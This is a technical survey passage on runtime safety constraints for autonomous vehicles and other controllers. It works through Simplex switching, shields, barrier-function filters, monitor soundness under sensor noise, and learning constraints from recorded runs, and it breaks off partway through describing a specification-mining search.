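# Learned runtime constraints for autonomous systems and how to make them transparent

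## Runtime limits on a controller that cannot be fully verified

The controller of an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a spacecraft, is software that reads the sensors many times a second and chooses the next action. If engineers cannot prove that the controller always acts safely, they can limit what it may do while it runs. Each limit is a runtime constraint, and together the constraints define a safety envelope, the set of states or actions within which the system may operate. A monitor evaluates a constraint during operation and reports whether it holds or is about to fail. An enforcer blocks, changes or replaces an action that would break it. Engineers can write constraints by hand, from physics and experience. When a system is too complicated for that, they may prefer to learn constraints from data, but then someone has to establish that the learned constraints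 are right.

### Why verification before deployment falls short

Verifying a controller means proving that it meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Such proofs require a lot of computation for neural networks. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore has two modes, and a proof may have to work through combinations of modes, whose number can double with each added unit. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early solver for these proofs, showed that verifying even simple properties of such a network is NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that exact tools rely on a case-splitting search that can take exponentially long. Faster tools replace the search with an approximation,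 so they may fail to prove properties that are true.

Verification tools now handle far larger networks than in 2017, yet Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem. One of their benchmarks uses a version of the object detector YOLO with a much smaller backbone and images of 52 by 52 pixels. Another uses vision transformers cut down to two or three layers. The property to prove is often local, meaning that the answer for one particular image must not change when every pixel may shift slightly, by up to 1/255 of the brightness range for the transformers. Such a proof falls far short of showing that a car will stop. Even on image classifiers trained specifically to make these proofs succeed, a leading verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 checks,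 with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. The competition also includes properties that must hold over a whole state space, but only for control tasks with two to six state variables.

Road testing does not make up for the lack of full verification. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is lower than human drivers'. Any change to the code invalidates the evidence.

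If the enforcer can always keep the system inside the envelope, whatever the controller proposes, then the safety argument rests on the enforcer and its monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that proving the safety of this arrangement gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the controller. Jackson and colleagues call the part on which safety depends the small trusted base. It needs protection from the rest of the system, because a monitor that shares an operating system with the neural network fails if that operating system crashes. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, therefore ran the network and the safety functions in two isolated domains on one chip. Hobbs and colleagues caution that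 a runtime limit is no substitute for having some confidence in the controller itself.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Consider a car that drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Up to τ seconds may pass before the brakes take effect, and in that time the car covers vτ metres. Braking at a constant deceleration b then takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b) metres. The car can stop in time if

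d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with τ = 0.5 s and b = 6 m/s², the right-hand side is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m. At 10 m/s, it is 13.3 m.

The constraint has to be stricter than "do not touch the obstacle". Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the first set but not the second, because no control input can prevent the crash.

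The deceleration of 6 m/s² assumes a reasonable road surface. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 m to stop. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which engineers intend it to operate, such as road type, weather, light and speed range. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists this domain among the assumptions on which a learned component's expected behaviour depends.

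### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex architecture is the best-known way to enforce a constraint of this kind. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, attributes it to Sha's 2001 work and traces its use in aircraft flight control and spacecraft autonomy. The architecture has four parts. The main controller is capable but unverified. The fallback controller is simple and verified, and often does little more than bring the system to a safe stop. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still recover the system from its current state, and a switch, the enforcer here, selects which controller's command reaches the brakes and motors. The Boeing 777 has a similar pairing, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

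In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out as an algorithm, each control cycle runs as follows:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to by the next cycle.
3. If the predicted state satisfies the constraint, the switch passes the action on unchanged.
4. Otherwise the switch discards the action and applies the fallback's command.

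Suppose the car's cycle lasts 0.1 s and the main controller, having failed to detect the obstacle, keeps proposing a steady 20 m/s. At 46 m from the obstacle, the predicted distance is 44 m, which exceeds the 43.3 m needed to stop, so the switch allows the action. One cycle later the predicted distance is 42 m, so the switch hands control to the fallback, which brakes at 6 m/s². In the worst case, the car travels 10 m before the brakes take effect and another 33.3 m while braking, stopping about 0.7 m from the obstacle.

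The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. If it returns control as soon as the constraint holds again, it does so in this example when the car has slowed to about 1.3 m/s. A main controller that still commands acceleration will trigger the fallback again at once, and control may switch rapidly between the two. Designers can instead latch the switch so that the fallback keeps control until a release condition is met, such as a person's approval.

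Many systems have no short formula for their recoverable states, so the monitor can instead simulate the fallback's manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that the fallback be verified. The fallback proposes a sequence of commands, beginning with the one the main controller wants. A decision module accepts the sequence only after checking that it keeps the system safe indefinitely, and otherwise continues with the last sequence it accepted. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, the neural network controllers caused a collision when used directly, while the same networks under the decision module kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

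Simplex does not supply the constraint. Nesti and colleagues, who tested the architecture on a real inverted pendulum and a small rover, note that engineers must design a new switching rule for each system. They could calculate a region from which the safe controller would recover the pendulum, but they resorted to a safety envelope for the rover because it is hard to write equations that cover the unsafe situations a vehicle may meet.

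### Correcting single actions

Handing over to a fallback is unnecessary when a small correction would be enough. Two techniques correct individual actions and leave the main controller in place.

Shielding comes from work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places the enforcer, called a shield, either before or after the agent. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the agent lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones.

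The shield is computed in advance from a coarse, conservative model of the environment and a safety requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The computation treats the system and its environment as players in a game. The environment makes the worst possible moves, and the system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The shield permits only actions that leave the system able to win. Planning ahead is essential for anything with momentum, since a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) observe in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that older enforcement methods may act too late because they step in only when the observed behaviour is about to break the rule.

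Suppose that braking commands take effect immediately for the car at 44 m and 20 m/s, and that τ is kept as a margin. A shield built on the braking constraint would remove "accelerate" and "hold speed" from the available actions. It would still allow braking at 4 m/s², because the next state, 42.0 m at 19.6 m/s, satisfies the constraint, which requires at least 41.8 m at that speed. Simplex would have applied the full 6 m/s². However, Könighofer and colleagues report that analysing every action in every reachable state in advance becomes computationally intractable for large environments. With continuous states and actions, finding the most permissive enforcer is in general undecidable.

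Filtering with a barrier function suits continuous systems. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the car, h = d − vτ − v²/(2b) will do; it is the number of metres to spare. To stay safe, the system needs h never to fall below zero. One could forbid h to shrink at all, but then the car could never approach anything. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, let h shrink, but ever more slowly near the boundary:

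dh/dt ≥ −α·h, with α > 0.

In general, α may be any increasing function of h that equals zero when h is zero. At each instant, the filter chooses the action closest to the main controller's proposal among those that satisfy this inequality. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form, which minimises the squared distance ‖u − u_nom‖² between the applied action u and the proposed action u_nom, subject to the inequality. This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly enough for control.

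For the car, with acceleration a, the inequality becomes

a ≤ (αh − v)/(τ + v/b).

With α = 1 per second, the filter does not affect a car holding a steady 20 m/s until 63.3 m, where h = 20. It then requires braking, gentle at first. A car still doing 20 m/s would have to brake at 3.5 m/s² at 50 m and at 5.2 m/s² on the boundary. With α = 5, the filter does not intervene until 47.3 m and then acts more abruptly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents this adjustability as the advantage over filters that typically intervene only at the edge of the safe set.

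The guarantee holds only if some available action satisfies the inequality. If the tyres can manage only 3 m/s², the vehicle cannot reach the 5.2 m/s² required at the boundary, and the quadratic program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats such conflicts between safety and actuator limits as a general weakness of these filters, and derives conditions that rule them out for linear systems. Not every h works, either. If h = d, its rate of change is −v, which the present acceleration does not affect, so the filter would have nothing to correct. Finding a suitable h is the hard part of the method, which is one reason researchers train neural networks to serve as barrier functions.

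### Two meanings of transparency

An enforcer that rejects everything is safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues point out that their own safety theorem allows for such an enforcer. The theorem guarantees safety whatever the main and fallback controllers do, provided that the system starts with a safe command sequence and the decision module accepts only safe ones, and a module that accepts nothing meets the second condition. They therefore prove another theorem, which they call transparency, giving three conditions under which the main controller's own command reaches the system at every step, as if the enforcer were not there. Every command of the main controller must leave some way of staying safe indefinitely; the fallback controller must find a safe sequence beginning with that command whenever one exists; and the decision module must accept all safe sequences and no others.

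Enforcement researchers call an enforcer "transparent" if it leaves already safe behaviour unchanged, a property also known as non-interference. Hobbs and colleagues call a closely related aim nuisance freedom, and use "transparency" to mean that the people who work with the system understand what it will do. This second sense is the one that matters for learned constraints. From here on, "transparency" means only the degree to which engineers and certifiers can tell what a constraint means, where it came from and whether it holds.

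A constraint's transparency is independent of how often it interferes needlessly. For example, a rule that forbids the car to move is easy to understand but interferes with everything, while a neural network that separated recoverable from unrecoverable states without error would never interfere needlessly, but people could not read it. The braking constraint is transparent because an engineer can derive it in three lines, measure b on a test track, and see in which direction an error in τ would shift the result.

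### Limits that nobody can easily write down

The braking constraint assumes that the distance d is correct. In a real car, d comes from a camera, a radar or a LiDAR (a laser scanner), usually through a neural network. If that network overstates the distance by 5 m, the monitor in the Simplex example reads 44 m when the true distance is 39 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s even though every part of the enforcer worked as designed. Jackson and colleagues stress that the usual Simplex design leaves perception inside the trusted base, so perception errors can invalidate the whole safety argument.

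Another runtime constraint could specify when to trust the perception, but there is little to derive it from. *CAMUS* (2019) notes that there is no exact description of what a pedestrian is or looks like, least of all one that allows for weather, light and camera angle. Jackson and colleagues illustrate why simple rules work badly with a monitor that counts LiDAR reflections from the path ahead during snowfall. A threshold loose enough to ignore the snowflakes may also ignore a motorcycle that blocks less than a tenth of the points, while a strict one makes the vehicle brake for snow on an empty road. An algorithm that tells snow from obstacles could avoid both errors, but it would probably be too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a conventional monitor with its own perception cannot be verifiable, intervene sparingly and protect reliably all at once.

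Their own proposal is for the main controller to select sensor readings as evidence that the road is clear, and for the monitor to do only the simpler job of checking that evidence. This shrinks the trusted base, but someone must still specify how much evidence is enough, which is much harder for camera images than for laser points.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had the same problem with an Audi network that turns camera images into the car's next waypoint. They could not easily express the relevant road situations as constraints on pixels, so they trained an additional component to recognise them, which meant the condition itself was learned. Zheng and colleagues likewise expect engineers to use tests to set numerical thresholds that they cannot derive from a formal model, and warn that this calibration does not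 make the thresholds formal guarantees.

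## When a runtime constraint is correct

A threshold that engineers set from tests can wrongly admit states from which a crash is unavoidable, or reject states that are harmless. A formula derived by hand can fail in the same two ways, so correctness can be defined without referring to where the constraint came from.

### Soundness and permissiveness

A constraint is sound if everything it admits is in fact safe. Its permissiveness is how much safe behaviour it admits. The car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s needs 43.3 m to stop, given a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s². If engineers had assumed a deceleration of 8 m/s², the constraint would have required only 35 m. It would have been unsound, because a car that triggered braking at 35 m would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. If they had instead assumed a delay of 1 s, the constraint would have required 53.3 m. It would have been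 sound but would have forbidden 10 m of safe approach.

An enforcer that rejects everything is sound but useless, so researchers also compare how permissive enforcers are. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three kinds of enforcer by the set of states in which each one leaves the main controller's action unchanged. An enforcer with a larger set intervenes less often. The size of the set depends partly on the controller, because a cautious controller seldom needs correcting.

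### Invariance

The constraint "not yet crashed", or d > 0, is too weak for the car. At 20 m/s and 20 m from the obstacle, the car satisfies it but will hit the obstacle at 16.7 m/s even under full braking. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that ordinary software can often check the critical property itself and halt when that property is violated, but a physical system cannot go back in time and try something else.

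The constraint d > 0 lacks invariance, which means that from every admitted state some admitted action keeps the system safe. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) states the condition formally. A set C is a safe control invariant set if it contains no unsafe state and

for every state x in C there is an action u such that f(x, u) is in C,

where f gives the next state. Since the next state is again in C, the same argument applies to the step after it, and so on. A condition on single steps therefore guarantees safety for all time.

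The braking constraint meets this condition. Take the margin h = d − vτ − v²/(2b), and suppose again that the brakes respond at once and that τ is only a reserve. Under full braking the speed falls at rate b, so

dh/dt = −v + bτ + v = bτ.

With τ = 0.5 s and b = 6 m/s², full braking increases the margin by 3 m every second until the car stops, and the car can then stay stopped. Full braking therefore keeps the car inside the envelope if it starts there. If the brakes actually respond late, distance and speed no longer determine what happens next, so the state must also include commands sent to the brakes but not yet carried out.

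A constraint can admit only safe states and still fail to be invariant. Suppose a learned constraint agrees with the braking formula except that it rejects all distances between 30 and 32 m, where the training data had a gap. A car at 33 m and 10 m/s is in no danger, since it can stop within 8.3 m. But it cannot stop within 1 m, so it will soon enter the rejected band whatever it does, leaving the enforcer with no permitted action. Testing states one at a time would not reveal this fault.

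Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest invariant set that contains no unsafe states. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no fixed rule for choosing actions can guarantee safety for all time from a state outside this set. From a state inside the kernel, an action is safe exactly when every state it could lead to is also in the kernel. An enforcer that permits all these safe actions and no others is as permissive as a sound enforcer can be.

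### True and measured distance

Whether the car crashes depends on its true distance from the obstacle, but the monitor receives only a measurement. Because of this partial observation, a constraint on measurements is perfectly sound only if it rejects every measurement that an unsafe state could produce.

Suppose that the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 3 m either way. At 20 m/s, every true distance below 43.3 m is unsafe, and such distances can produce readings of up to 46.3 m. The constraint on the reading d̂ must therefore be

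d̂ ≥ vτ + v²/(2b) + 3.

A car whose true distance is at least 49.3 m always satisfies the constraint. Between 43.3 and 49.3 m the car is safe, but whether it satisfies the constraint depends on the measurement error. The extra 3 m matter little on a motorway but a great deal in a car park, where even a stationary car violates the constraint when the reading is below 3 m.

Mitsch and Platzer give the general rule that the invariant must hold for every true value within ±Δ of the measurement, where Δ is the largest possible sensor error. They also show how past measurements can narrow this range. Suppose the car holds a steady 20 m/s and the first reading is 50 m, so the true distance is between 47 and 53 m. After 0.1 s, it must be between 45 and 51 m. The second reading is 46 m. On its own, this reading would allow any distance from 43 to 49 m and would violate the constraint. Together, the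 two readings leave only 45 to 49 m, and all of these distances are safe.

Keeping a running range also exposes slow drift. If a monitor checks only whether each pair of consecutive readings is consistent with the model, small discrepancies can add up to 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps without any single pair failing the check. Both methods assume the sensor error never exceeds Δ. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, to detect faults and correct outliers.

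Learned perception seldom comes with such a bound. If a network sometimes misses an obstacle altogether, an unsafe state can produce the observation "clear road". A perfectly sound constraint has to reject that observation, which rules out nearly all driving. A monitor that receives only a network's estimates has the same problem.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measures how much behaviour is lost in this way. One of the shields tested uses the approach of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). It keeps a list of every state that the observations so far have not ruled out, and allows an action only if the system can stay safe from all of them. The list ignores probabilities, so a state with a probability of 0.0001 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.49. In TaxiNet, a simulated aircraft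 that follows a runway centreline by camera, the shield blocked almost every run at the first step. In a grid world with 50 states but only three possible observations, 98–99% of runs got stuck because the shield blocked every available action.

Scarbro and Mangal propose a shield that takes probabilities into account. From labelled data, they estimate a range for the probability of each perception output in each state. The shield then tracks every belief about the current state that is compatible with those ranges, and admits an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability under all of these beliefs. In their worked example, the probability of being in state 1 is initially between 0.4 and 0.6. The system then makes an observation whose probability is 0.7–0.9 in state 1 and 0.2–0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible updated probability of state 1 is

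0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54.

An action that is safe only in state 1 therefore passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.6.

This shield made TaxiNet usable but hardly safe. At the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5% of runs failed and 21.5% got stuck. In the grid world, 6% failed and 80% got stuck. The formal guarantee also weakens with every step. With a threshold of 0.95, the guaranteed probability that a 20-step run stays safe is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Formulas mined from recorded runs involve a similar trade-off between false alarms and misses.

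### Testing one proposal at a time

When a monitor is allowed a small error rate, it matters which error the rate measures. A natural design tests each proposed action separately and admits an unsafe one with probability at most α, for example 0.05. (This α is unrelated to the coefficient in the barrier inequality.) *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design fails when the controller can try again after a rejection.

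Suppose that a planner looks for a way past the obstacle and proposes ten swerves, each through a different gap. All ten gaps are too narrow. For each gap, the monitor relies on a separate noisy width measurement and wrongly admits the swerve with probability 0.05. The car carries out the first swerve that passes. The probability that the monitor rejects all ten is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so an unsafe swerve gets through with probability 0.40. For k independent tries the probability is

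1 − (1 − α)^k,

which reaches 0.92 at k = 50. The planner need not be malicious, because trying again is simply how many learned planners work.

The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. If one shared measurement error determines the result of all ten tests, ten tries are no riskier than one. If no two tests err together, the probability of at least one error is kα, or 0.5 for ten tries. Engineers could divide α by the number of proposals, but they would have to limit that number in advance, and every test would become stricter.

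Wan and colleagues instead require the monitor to certify a whole set of actions. An action is viable in state x if it preserves safety now and leaves the fallback controller able to take over. Let V(x) be the set of viable actions in the true state, and let Â be the set that the monitor certifies. The monitor is setwise sound at level ᾱ if

P(Â contains an action outside V(x)) ≤ ᾱ.

If the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a cycle of 0.1 s, a reading of 47 m puts the true distance between 44 and 50 m. The monitor certifies the actions that are viable at every distance in this range. Since 44 m is the worst case, these are the braking commands from about 3.5 to 6 m/s². Even if the controller proposes fifty different accelerations, the certified set stays the same and is no more likely to be wrong, because it can be wrong only if the true distance is below 44 m.

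In their first theorem, Wan and colleagues prove that the highest probability with which any controller can get a non-viable action executed equals the probability that Â contains one. If the system executes a non-viable proposal, that proposal must have been in Â. Conversely, a worst-case controller that knows the true state can pick a non-viable action whenever Â contains one. Setwise soundness is therefore necessary and sufficient for a limit on executing non-viable actions that holds for every controller. It is not necessary for avoiding accidents, since an action that lacks a proof of viability may still turn out harmless.

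The theorem relies on a no-bypass rule. The system executes the proposal if it is in Â and otherwise switches to the fallback, and the controller has no other route to the brakes and motors. The controller also must not be able to weaken the check. The monitor can safely restrict Â further to actions that the controller suggests. But if the monitor waives the check whenever the controller reports high confidence, a controller that always reports high confidence will always bypass it.

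### The bound over a whole run

A vehicle makes many decisions, and the second part of the theorem adds up their risks. Over T decisions,

P(safety violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η,

where ᾱ_t is the setwise error level at decision t. The term η is the probability that the design-time safety case fails, for instance because the fallback cannot recover the vehicle after all.

The bound does not depend on the controller. If every certified set is sound and the safety case holds, each executed action is either a viable proposal or a handover to the fallback from a state the fallback can handle, whatever the controller proposes. Another controller would lead the vehicle into other situations, but the error levels must hold in every situation, so the sum does not change. The same bound applies even to a hostile controller that knows the true state, or to one that engineers swap in during the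 run. A poor controller reduces performance, because its proposals fall outside Â more often and the fallback takes over.

Because the bound adds up the risk from every decision, long runs require a very low error level at each one. With ᾱ = 0.05 at each decision, the bound reaches 1 after 20 decisions, or two seconds at ten decisions per second. An hour of driving at that rate takes 36,000 decisions, so keeping the total risk below 1% would require an error level of about 3 in 10 million per decision.

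Wan and colleagues therefore recommend confining all statistical uncertainty to the state estimate. The estimator gives a range of possible states at every step, and the true state must stay within these ranges for the entire run with probability at least 1 − Γ. The monitor then uses a deterministic calculation to certify only actions that are viable at every state in the range. The bound becomes Γ + η. If the ±3 m limit holds throughout a trip with probability 0.999, and η is 0.0001, the risk for the trip is at most 0.0011, however many decisions the trip involves.

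A Simplex system with one proposal per cycle and exact measurements is a special case in which only η remains. Barrier-function filters are also unaffected by repeated tries if the state is known exactly and the model is correct, because they too select from a set of permitted actions.

### A limit on every monitor

The theorem assumes that some monitor can achieve a low error level and still be useful. Wan and colleagues prove that this depends on how well the sensors distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Take two states, x and x′, and an action that is viable in x but not in x′. Three quantities matter:

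- ᾱ limits the probability that, in x′, the certified set contains a non-viable action.
- β is the highest probability with which the monitor may withhold the action in x, where it is safe.
- δ measures how distinguishable the states are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that x and x′ give to any event the monitor could register (the total variation distance). It is 0 if the states look identical and 1 if a monitor can always tell them apart.

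For every possible monitor,

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The monitor admits the action in x′ with probability at most ᾱ. The probability of any event is at most δ higher in x, so the monitor admits the action in x with probability at most ᾱ + δ. It must also admit the action in x with probability at least 1 − β, which gives the inequality.

Consider the action "hold 20 m/s for one more cycle". The car travels 2 m in that time, so the action is viable only from 45.3 m. It is viable at 45.6 m but not at 45.0 m. Suppose that every sensor error between −3 and +3 m is equally likely. The readings from the two distances then range over 42.6–48.6 m and 42.0–48.0 m. These ranges overlap by nine tenths, so δ = 0.1. If ᾱ is 0.05, then

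β ≥ 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85.

The monitor must withhold the safe action at 45.6 m at least 85% of the time. A threshold of 47.7 m on the reading achieves this minimum, admitting the action 5% of the time at 45.0 m and 15% at 45.6 m. No neural network, however well trained, could do better on the same readings. If the two distances were 6 m apart, their readings would never overlap and there would be no trade-off.

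When δ is zero, collecting more of the same data does not help. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to operate safely in that case. Engineers may be able to prove in advance that the system never reaches the unsafe state. The monitor can be limited to certifying actions that are viable in both states, such as firm braking for the car. If no such action exists, the fallback takes over.

*Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, a companion paper by Wan, Du and colleagues (2026), calculates how far apart safe and unsafe states must be to be told apart when sensor noise is normally distributed. Keeping both error rates at or below 5% requires a distance of 3.29 standard deviations. For a sensor with a standard deviation of 1 m, that is 3.29 m for a single reading, or 1.65 m for the average of four independent readings.

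The paper also shows that telling two particular states apart can be much easier than certifying an action. The braking constraint depends on distance, speed and road grip. A car that cannot measure grip can tell "near, on ice" from "far, on dry asphalt" by distance alone, but it cannot certify that it will stop, because the road might be icy at any distance. In a simulated industrial machine, the measurement plan that was best for telling safe and unsafe states apart could not certify a hot restart with any number of measurements. Moving 0.23% of the measurements to a different type of scan made certification possible after 127 measurements. The machine model was built for the study and its safety limits are illustrative, so the figures demonstrate the effect but do not indicate how common it is in practice.

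### What the theorems take for granted

The bounds require the no-bypass rule, the design-time safety case, and a technical condition that always holds when the number of possible actions is finite. They also assume a single enforcer between the controller and the actuators, so a system with several enforcers on separate channels would need a new risk accounting.

The state estimate is harder to get right. Its error level must hold for every controller, but a level calibrated with one controller may not hold for another, which may take the car into situations where perception is worse. The ranges must also cover all state variables at the same time. Wan and colleagues give the example of 13 variables, each with its own 95% range. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are correct at once only 51% of the time.

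Above all, the theorems assume that someone has already worked out V(x), the viable actions in each state. Wan and colleagues explicitly leave open how to do this. For the car, the braking formula gives V(x). For more complicated systems, researchers can try to compute an invariant set in advance. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the methods generally do not scale to systems with many state variables, and that the resulting sets may be far smaller than the viability kernel.

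It is often easier to start from a small set of states that are obviously safe, such as a parked car, an aircraft circling in empty airspace, or a spacecraft in a suitable orbit. Any state from which the fallback can safely reach this set is also viable. *CESAR* (2023) builds such regions by symbolic calculation. It begins with the states from which a single action, continued forever, is safe, and then repeatedly adds the states from which one step leads into the region found so far. Every region in the sequence is invariant, so engineers can stop the calculation at any point and still have a sound constraint.

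Which states a constraint accepts depends on the chosen fallback. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 39 m from an obstacle, can no longer stop in time, so a constraint based on braking alone rejects this state, even though the car may still be able to swerve into an empty lane. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore simulates several fallback manoeuvres during operation and accepts a state if at least one of them works. In its example, a vehicle moving in a plane can stop or swerve to either side, and each manoeuvre works in some states where the others fail.

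All these calculations need a model that predicts the effect of each action. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that if engineers learn the model from data, they must include its error in the analysis, either as a bounded disturbance or as a probability distribution. If tests put the car's deceleration at 6 ± 0.5 m/s², the bounded version uses the lowest value, 5.5 m/s², and the distance required at 20 m/s rises from 43.3 to 46.4 m.

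## Learning a constraint from recorded runs

A bound on a model's error is useful only if there is a model, and nobody has equations that predict a crash from the pixels seen by a car that steers by camera. Engineers can instead record many runs of the car and fit a constraint to the recordings. The method depends on what the recordings contain. A simulator can produce both crashes and safe runs, so a learner can look for a condition that separates them. When the recordings come from competent drivers, almost all the runs are safe, and the learner has to infer the constraint from what the drivers avoided.

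### Runs labelled safe or unsafe

Learning from labelled runs usually takes four steps:

1. Simulate the system many times, varying the starting positions, the weather and the obstacles.
2. Label each run safe or unsafe according to the true safety property, such as a minimum distance.
3. Cut off the last h steps of every run. Whatever still separates the safe runs from the unsafe ones is then visible h steps before the outcome, so the constraint predicts.
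4. Fit a constraint over variables that the system can observe in operation, such as camera images and speed.

The learned constraint expresses a requirement about the world as a condition on sensor data. When the sensors capture only part of the world's state, there may be no condition that matches the requirement exactly.

If the constraint is a logical formula, researchers call the task specification mining. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) defines the task as finding a formula that every run in a set P satisfies and no run in a set N satisfies. Its algorithm tries small formulas before larger ones and stops at the first that separates the two sets. Timing makes the search harder. In each of two runs, an obstacle may appear and then the brakes engage, but only the run with the longer delay between these events ends in a crash. Only a formula that refers to delays can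 separate such runs, and *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) deals with this case.

Exact separation also requires consistently labeled data. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) point out that identical observations can have different labels because one simulation ended safely and another did not. Engineers could treat all such observations as unsafe, but the resulting monitor would be very conservative, and people tend to ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms. Torfah and colleagues prefer to allow both missed dangers and false alarms, but penalize missed dangers more heavily.

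Torfah and colleagues learned a decision tree from 500 simulations of TaxiNet, in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft. The tree, a branching series of questions about its inputs, determined when to switch from the network to a safe controller. The first tree used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. In many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The tree could not include a rule about skid marks until the researchers noticed the problem and added skid marks to the inputs. The group later presented such monitors as a way to learn a system's operational design domain and raise an alarm when the system is about to leave it.

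Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, searched directly for the boundary between safe and hazardous conditions. A network's wrong output is not always dangerous, since a car that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian still stops. The search therefore covers combinations of a driving scenario and a network's behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm splits this large space into smaller problems and solves them together. In a driving study, this algorithm found the boundary more effectively and efficiently than an ordinary genetic algorithm. Sharifi also trained networks to forecast, during operation, whether a safety requirement is about to fail.

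### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about how measured quantities behave over time. Its formulas combine inequalities such as d > 5 with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. G means "always" and F means "at some point", and an interval can restrict either one to a stretch of time. For example,

G(d > 5 and d < 15)

requires a car to stay between 5 and 15 m behind the car in front at all times.

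STL also gives each run a robustness value, which measures how far the run is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. The inequality d > 5 has robustness d − 5. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value over time and F takes the largest.

Suppose the distances in a short run are 12, 9, 6 and 8 m. The smaller of d − 5 and 15 − d at the four steps is 3, 4, 1 and 3. The robustness of the run is the minimum, 1, so the car satisfied the formula with 1 m to spare. If the third distance had been 4 m, the robustness would have been −1. A learner can use these values to tell a formula that is slightly wrong about a run from one that is badly wrong.

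### Mining a warning rule for two driving tasks

In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2025), Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues mined STL formulas for two simulated driving tasks. They wanted monitors that people could read, because earlier decision-tree monitors had grown to hundreds of nodes.

In the car-following task, a car steers by camera behind a black lead car. A dark box beside the road can make the car misjudge where the lead car is, and it may then hit the box. A run is safe if the distance between the cars always stays between 5 and 15, as in the formula above. In the traffic-cone task, a car has to detect three cones and change lanes before touching them. Nesterini and colleagues simulated 2,000 training runs and 400 test runs for each task, and cut the last 100 simulation steps from every run. About 15% of the car-following runs and about 5% of the cone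 runs were unsafe.

The user supplies a grammar that fixes which variables and operators a formula may contain. Here the variables included the number of black pixels in the image and the sizes of the boxes that an object detector draws. A formula could have at most seven operators and inequalities. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw a random formula from the grammar, leaving its numbers open.
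2. Choose the numbers that make the formula's cost on the training runs as low as possible.
3. Replace a random part of the formula with a new random part, and choose the numbers again.
4. If the new formula costs less, continue from it. If it costs more by an amount Δ, continue from it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T).
5. Lower T gradually, and repeat from step 3 until the cost is at most 0.05 or the search has made 50 changes.

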